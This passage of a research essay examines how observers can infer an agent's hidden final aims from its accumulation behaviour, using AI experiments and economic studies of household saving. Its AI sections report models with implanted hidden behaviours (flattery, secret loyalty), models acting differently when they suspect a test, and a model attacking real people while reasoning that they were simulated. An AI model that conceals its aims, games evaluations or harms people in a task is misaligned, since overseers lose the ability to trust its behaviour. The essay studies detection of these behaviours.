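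In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

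Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. They didn't test this explanation, but the behaviour itself is enough to mislead an observer. Suppose someone sees the model take a key and wants to know whether it needs one. If an agent without a use for keys never took them, the pickup would settle the question. With pickup rates of 100% and 17%, it gives odds of about 6 to 1, or 1.8 nats. If the key lies on one of two equally good paths, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. (These figures combine results from different grids, so they are only rough.)

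A habit of this kind doesn't affect the goal signature if both agents have it, because subtracting one path from the other cancels it. But the observer needs to know how the same model behaves under each goal, or at least without any special goal. Otherwise, a model that always collects a little too much of something may appear to be saving it for the end.

Mistaken beliefs also cause misleading deviations. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. The model may have been heading for the correct goal with an inaccurate idea of where things were.

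The probe could also estimate the goal's location before the model moved, when there was no path to infer it from. Even on the largest grids, its best estimate was on average less than two squares from the true goal. Reading a planner's internal state could in principle avoid the turnpike problem altogether. In this experiment, though, the prompt marked the goal, so the probe was recovering information already in the model's input. A final aim that came from training and appeared nowhere in the prompt might be much harder to find. Another probe, which predicted the model's coming moves, got the next move right in 66% of cases but all of the next five right in at most 7%.

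### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can study aims that the prompt doesn't mention by training a model to have one and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter and defer to users, some oppose AI regulation, and some are secretly loyal to a country. A language-model agent acts as the investigator, questioning a model over several turns with a choice of tools and then trying to identify its hidden behaviour. Investigators did best with scaffolded black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

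This is encouraging for observers who cannot inspect a system's internals, but such audits are easier than the turnpike problem in two ways. The investigator can ask questions and create new situations, whereas the observer in the basic turnpike problem can only watch. The implanted behaviours also appear whenever the right occasion arises. Flattery, for example, resembles a running payoff that the model can collect in every conversation. A secret loyalty could be closer to a final aim if the model acted on it only once, after years of ordinary work. An audit would then have to bring the final situation forward, much as shortening the deadline does.

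### When the model suspects a test

Presenting an agent with the final situation early works only if it responds as it would in the real one. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers agents that behave differently in tests, and recent findings suggest that current models often have the chance to do so. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

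Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic tried to measure this in its audits by having an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model became more careful and others in which it became more reckless because it thought nothing was real.

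The second possibility is a practical concern. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

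Good behaviour is weaker evidence when an agent suspects a test. Suppose an agent with a worrying aim acts on it in 20% of situations when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. An agent without the aim never acts that way. If neither suspects anything, 14 tests without a bad act are enough for 3 nats of evidence that the aim is absent. If the agents suspect a test 90% of the time, the worrying one acts on its aim in only 2% of tests, and the observer needs about 150 tests without a bad act. In both cases, a single bad act would be conclusive evidence of the aim. The calculation is pessimistic because a real agent may suspect a test and still behave as usual.

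An agent has less reason to suspect a test when researchers observe its ordinary work, such as its daily purchases, than when they stage a scenario. Near a turnpike, though, those purchases reveal little about its final aims. Staged deadlines and unusual offers would reveal more, but they are also the events most likely to make the agent suspicious.

### An experiment on the accumulation phase

None of these experiments measured goal signatures during a long phase in which agents with different final aims gather the same resources. A direct test would need a simulated economy with a known turnpike and several stocks, such as steel, power, docks and building land. Researchers would give agents the same starting stocks and running costs but different terminal payoffs, such as payoffs for ships or for houses. They would record every purchase, and an observer trained on other runs would estimate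 each agent's final aim at each date. The records should also let researchers examine the mix of resources, the pace of investment and the opening phase separately.

The experiment should include planners that compute the best path exactly, policies trained by reinforcement learning, and language-model agents. The exact planners would show how large the signature is under optimal planning. If a language model's signature was larger, something else would have to explain the difference, such as a habit or an early start on the final goal. To help measure such habits, researchers could include agents with no final aim and add a useless resource, like Arghal and colleagues' key. They would also have to check that the agents diverge at the end, because if an agent ignores its aim even in the closing phase, the lack of an early signature is not evidence about turnpikes.

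The number of runs needed could become a serious obstacle. In the one-resource example with a decay rate of 1, suppose the destinations are one unit apart and the stocks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. An experimenter then needs about 27 runs for each goal to have an 80% chance of detecting the signature five time units before the end, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting it ten time units before the end takes about 600,000 runs for each goal. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, as it easily might be with a language model, both numbers are a hundred times as large.

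A sensible experiment would therefore start with a weak pull towards the turnpike. At a decay rate of 0.1 in a 20-unit plan, the two stocks differ by 0.32 at the midpoint, and a few runs would reveal that difference even with the larger variation. The experimenters could then raise storage costs step by step and check whether the signature shrinks at the predicted rate. If it levels off instead, the agents are revealing their aims in some way that the theorems don't describe.

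Experiments would need more replication if the agents' aims came from training instead of a prompt. Two models trained separately can have different habits even if they have the same aim, so comparing one model that aims for ships with one that aims for houses would show little. Researchers would need to train several models independently for each aim and test the observer on models it had never seen. They could also tell half of the agents that someone is trying to infer their aim, and compare the signatures of the two groups.

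## Household saving: telling apart retirement, care and heirs

Economists have argued for decades about why households build up wealth. People save for retirement, for medical treatment or a nursing home they might need (a form of precautionary saving), and to leave something to their heirs (the bequest motive). Each of these aims first requires a growing stock of wealth, so someone who sees only the account balance has trouble telling them apart, much like an observer of planners near a turnpike. Households don't necessarily share a steady path, so their behaviour can't test the exponential theorems, but it can show which kinds of data have separated final aims in practice.

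### One dollar for two purposes

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002), in *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, calculated how much a bequest motive adds to saving. Their model household is young from 30 to 60 and old from 60 to 90. It may die before old age, its later income may be high or low, and it has a 20% chance of poor health and large medical costs. They made the bequest motive as strong as they thought plausible and added one consideration at a time.

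| What the model includes | Saving rate when young | Saving rate when old |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain lifespan | 10.0% | −11.3% |
| Uncertain income and medical costs as well | 14.0% | −3.6% |
| A bequest motive as well | 15.2% | 0.6% |

Two households that differ only in whether they care about their heirs have saving rates 1.2 percentage points apart when young and 4.2 points apart when old. Both save mainly for the worst cases, in which they live long, earn little and fall ill. In those cases nothing is left for the heirs, whatever the household wants. In the more likely good cases, the money saved for emergencies goes to the heirs anyway. Dynan and colleagues conclude that nobody can divide a household's wealth in advance into a part for old age and a part for heirs, because each dollar can serve both purposes.

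In 1998, close to half of American households said that leaving an inheritance was important, but only 8% named their children or estate as a reason for saving. This may be because households that would have saved almost as much without heirs don't think of heirs as the reason.

### How fast retirees spend

How fast people spend their savings in old age might be a better sign of why they saved than the amount they saved. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, used a survey that followed retired Americans aged 70 and over. Single people with low lifetime incomes had little wealth and ran it down. Those with middle and high incomes spent slowly and still had some wealth at very old ages. Couples in the top third of incomes grew richer until almost age 90, as long as both partners were alive.

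Such slow spending fits a bequest motive, but it also fits a strong fear of medical bills. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, fitted a model of retirement to data on 3,386 single retirees. When he used only the median wealth of each age group, the model fit about as well without a bequest motive as with one. Data on richer and poorer retirees helped separate the two motives, because fear of medical bills should matter most to those in the middle. The rich can pay for care themselves, and the poor can rely on Medicaid, the American public programme that covers care for people with few means. Retirees in the middle saved too little, compared with the other two groups, for this fear to be the main reason for slow spending.

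The death of a spouse is more informative than years of ordinary spending, because the couple's wealth then has to go to someone. De Nardi and colleagues compared couples in which one partner died with similar couples in which both survived. The bereaved households lost an extra $160,000 on average, starting up to six years before the death. About $22,000 of this was extra medical spending and $87,000 went to heirs other than the surviving spouse, which leaves about a third unexplained. *Couples' and Singles' Savings After Retirement* (De Nardi, French and Jones, 2015), an earlier paper by three of the same economists, had attributed a large share of the drop to medical expenses. So even a sudden fall in wealth was ambiguous until the economists looked at where the money went.

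Having children is a poor guide to who wants to leave money. Wealth grew at about the same rate in households with and without children. When a spouse died, childless couples left something to heirs other than the survivor in 40% of cases, compared with 30% for couples with children. Some economists had taken the similar spending of parents and childless people as evidence against bequest motives. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007), in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, suggest that the two groups may spend similarly for different reasons. Childless people may save more for care because they have no family to look after them, while parents may save more for their heirs.

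De Nardi and colleagues also removed the motives from their fitted model, separately and together. Average wealth falls by 14.8% without bequest motives, by 3.1% without medical costs, and by 42.5% without either. The bequest motive therefore accounts for 14.8% of wealth if we remove it first and 39.4% if we remove medical costs first. Much of the wealth serves both aims, so neither figure is the true share. Most households in the model save more for medical costs than for bequests, but couples and the rich, who own most of the wealth, save more for bequests. The published version, by De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

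### Insurance and annuities

Money is useful for any aim, but some financial products pay out only in particular circumstances. An annuity turns a lump sum into an income that stops when the owner dies. Long-term-care insurance pays for nursing homes and similar care. Whether a person buys or refuses such products can therefore hint at what they are saving for, in a way that the size of their savings doesn't.

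Suppose a widow has a one-in-five chance of needing care that costs $100,000. Without insurance, she keeps $100,000 in reserve, and four times out of five her heirs receive it. A policy at a fair price would cost $20,000 and free the other $80,000 for her to spend. If she doesn't care about leaving money, she gains a lot from the policy. If she values a dollar for her heirs about as much as a dollar for herself, the policy gives her only more certainty. Insurers also charge more than the fair price, and at the average American markup the policy would cost about $24,400. The extra $4,400 may be more than the certainty is worth to her.

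Lockwood tested this reasoning by comparing how many retirees owned each product with how many his model predicted.

| | Own care insurance | Own an annuity |
|---|---|---|
| Actual retirees in their seventies | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Model with a bequest motive | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Model without one, fitted to median wealth | 40.1% | 33.8% |

He fitted the first model to the insurance data but not to the annuity data, so its annuity prediction is the better test. When he fitted the model without a bequest motive to both wealth and insurance, it still predicted that 15.3% would own care insurance, and it predicted too little wealth for the richer retirees.

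The method works because the motives affect saving and insurance differently. More caution makes people save and insure more, more impatience makes them do less of both, and a bequest motive of the kind Lockwood estimates makes them save more but insure less. Patience is hard to estimate from the same data, since the fit changed only slightly when he raised the yearly discount factor from 0.84 to 0.975. A standard statistical test rejects his preferred model at the 5% level, though it rejects the version without bequests far more strongly.

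Economists had previously taken low ownership of care insurance as evidence against bequest motives, because the insurance protects an inheritance from nursing-home bills and people who care about their heirs should want it. Lockwood's opposite interpretation depends on people treating bequests as a luxury and not minding much if the amount is uncertain. Someone determined to leave at least enough for a grandchild's education might buy insurance to protect that sum. Buying insurance can therefore be evidence for or against a bequest motive, depending on how the buyer feels about risk to the inheritance.

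### Other reasons to refuse insurance

People may also refuse insurance because it is a bad product. Ameriks and colleagues mention reports that insurers contest many claims, that they may no longer exist when the customer needs care, and that a policy lapses if the customer stops paying. Public insurance can also discourage people from buying private cover, because Medicaid pays at least part of the bill for 70% of nursing-home residents and someone with private cover gives up some of that help.

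Lockwood asked how bad long-term care insurance would have to be to explain retirees' saving and insurance choices without a bequest motive. Buyers would have to pay $1.67 on top of each dollar of benefits, compared with an actual figure of about $0.22, or expect a more than 75% chance that the policy would vanish just before they were likely to need it. Underestimating the cost of care doesn't easily explain these choices either, because people who did so would buy little insurance but would also save less than retirees actually do.

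This makes a bequest motive more plausible, but price still matters. In Lockwood's model, a subsidy that brings insurance down to its fair price raises ownership from 4.3% to 15.6%. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term Care Insurance, Annuities, and the Under-Insurance Puzzle*, measured demand for a better policy than those on sale. More people wanted it than own insurance, but fewer than the models implied, so poor products seem to account for part of the gap between modelled demand and actual ownership.

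In a Canadian study, *Longevity, Health and Housing Risks Management in Retirement*, Michaud and St-Amour (2026) asked households about hypothetical annuities, care insurance and reverse mortgages (loans against a home). Bequest motives, risk aversion and the low value people place on money they would receive while disabled help to explain the low demand for these products. Lack of information and inertia account for the rest. Michaud and St-Amour also find evidence that public insurance displaces private insurance.

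Compulsory products avoid some of these difficulties because everyone has to buy one. In Singapore, savers had to choose between an annuity with higher payments and one that left more to their heirs. Liu, Song and Zhu (2023) found in *Intentional Bequest Motives and the Choice of Annuity* that about 20% chose the larger bequest. This is good evidence that some people want to leave money, but it doesn't show that the rest don't, since they may have other wealth to leave.

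The strong statistical result comes from data on thousands of people. Even if Lockwood's model is right, one retiree's lack of care insurance is only weak evidence of a bequest motive. About 96% of retirees have no care insurance in his model with a bequest motive, compared with 60% in the model without one that matches median wealth. Being uninsured therefore raises the odds of a bequest motive by a factor of only 1.6, or 0.47 nats.

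### Asking people to choose

An observer who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for a suitable purchase. Ameriks and colleagues designed hypothetical choices, including one in which people divided a sum of money between a locked box for long-term care and another for a bequest. Money in one box couldn't be used for the other purpose, so no dollar could serve both aims. This resembles offering a planner extra stock for delivery on the last day.

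Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2011) ran an online survey and combined the answers with a model of spending. They kept 938 responses after removing hasty or inconsistent ones, and based their estimates on the 498 from single people (*Internet Appendix for "The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?"*). They found that bequest motives extend well into the middle class and that dislike of Medicaid care is widespread. In an earlier pilot survey, respondents would have given up an average of $143,000 of their estates to receive care in a private facility instead of a Medicaid one. People seem to have strong motives both to leave bequests and to avoid Medicaid care, which the size of their savings couldn't show.

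The answers are about imaginary money, so the same people might act differently when ill. But bequests looked unimportant in answers to the open question about reasons for saving, while the locked boxes made people say what they would give up to leave one.

### Before retirement

The studies of retirees start with the wealth people already have. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2025), in *Saving Motives over the Life-Cycle*, asked whether the years before retirement contain further evidence. They showed that a model with a strong bequest motive and one with a weak bequest motive but more precautionary saving could fit the same spending in retirement equally well. But the two models made different predictions about how much people would have saved by retirement, how their wealth would have grown, and when they would claim their public pensions.

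Delaying a public pension works like buying an annuity. For Americans born between 1936 and 1938, claiming at 62 gave 80% of the full pension, and waiting until 70 gave 132.5%. People who wait spend money they could have left to heirs in exchange for extra income that ends at death, so those with a stronger bequest motive should claim earlier. Complaints about private insurers apply less to this evidence because the government provides the extra income.

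In Pashchenko and Porapakkarm's full model, precautionary saving accounts for 84% of average wealth at ages 25 to 29. The bequest motive accounts for more than half from about age 50, long before most people retire. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about a bequest motive from a 27-year-old's balance, as one would expect in an opening phase. Even at 55, one person's balance isn't enough to identify the motive, since higher pay or greater caution could produce the same amount. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm needed data from before and after retirement, and records that stopped at 45 would leave the later motives unresolved.

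These shares also depend on public policy. Saving for retirement plays a minor part in the model, but without public pensions it would account for 45% of average wealth at ages 65 to 69. The risk of medical bills accounts for only 1% of wealth before retirement, but it would account for more than half if people had neither health insurance nor a generous public safety net. So an aim can barely show in someone's savings because another institution already provides for it.

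The choice of resources has been the most useful of the three clues to a household's aim, provided that a resource serves one aim much better than another. The pace of spending helps mainly when an event such as a death shows who receives the money. The opening phase has helped only when combined with later behaviour.

### Differences from the turnpike problem

A household's aims are harder to infer than those of the planners in the theorems because the household doesn't know its own horizon. The end of the path usually shows the aim of a planner with a fixed deadline, but it can remain ambiguous for a household. If people knew when they would die and what their care would cost, anyone without a bequest motive would die with nothing, so the final balance would show whether someone wanted to leave a bequest. But someone who never cared about heirs may die early and leave a large estate, and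 years in a nursing home may use up the money a parent meant to leave.

People also make mistakes and stick to old habits, and Cochrane's calculations suggest that many of these errors cost them too little to notice. Researchers also have no reliable record of each person's aims to check their conclusions against. The survey behind Lockwood's data asked about the importance of leaving a bequest only once, in 1992, and fewer than 9% of his sample answered. Other researchers compared people's stated wishes with their insurance. One study found no connection, and another found that people who wanted to leave bequests were more likely to be insured. Lockwood points out that richer people tend both to want to leave bequests and to have insurance, so these comparisons neither contradict nor confirm his model.

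Households are easier to study in one respect, because most have no reason to hide what they are saving for. Someone who did want to hide it could give any answer to the question about the locked boxes at no cost, but refusing insurance to mislead an observer would be more expensive. In one of Lockwood's examples, a healthy 67-year-old woman with $200,000 and no bequest motive saves as cautiously as real retirees do. She would pay up to $97,700 just for the right to buy care insurance at the usual price, so going without it to pretend she was saving for heirs would cost her the equivalent of almost half her wealth.
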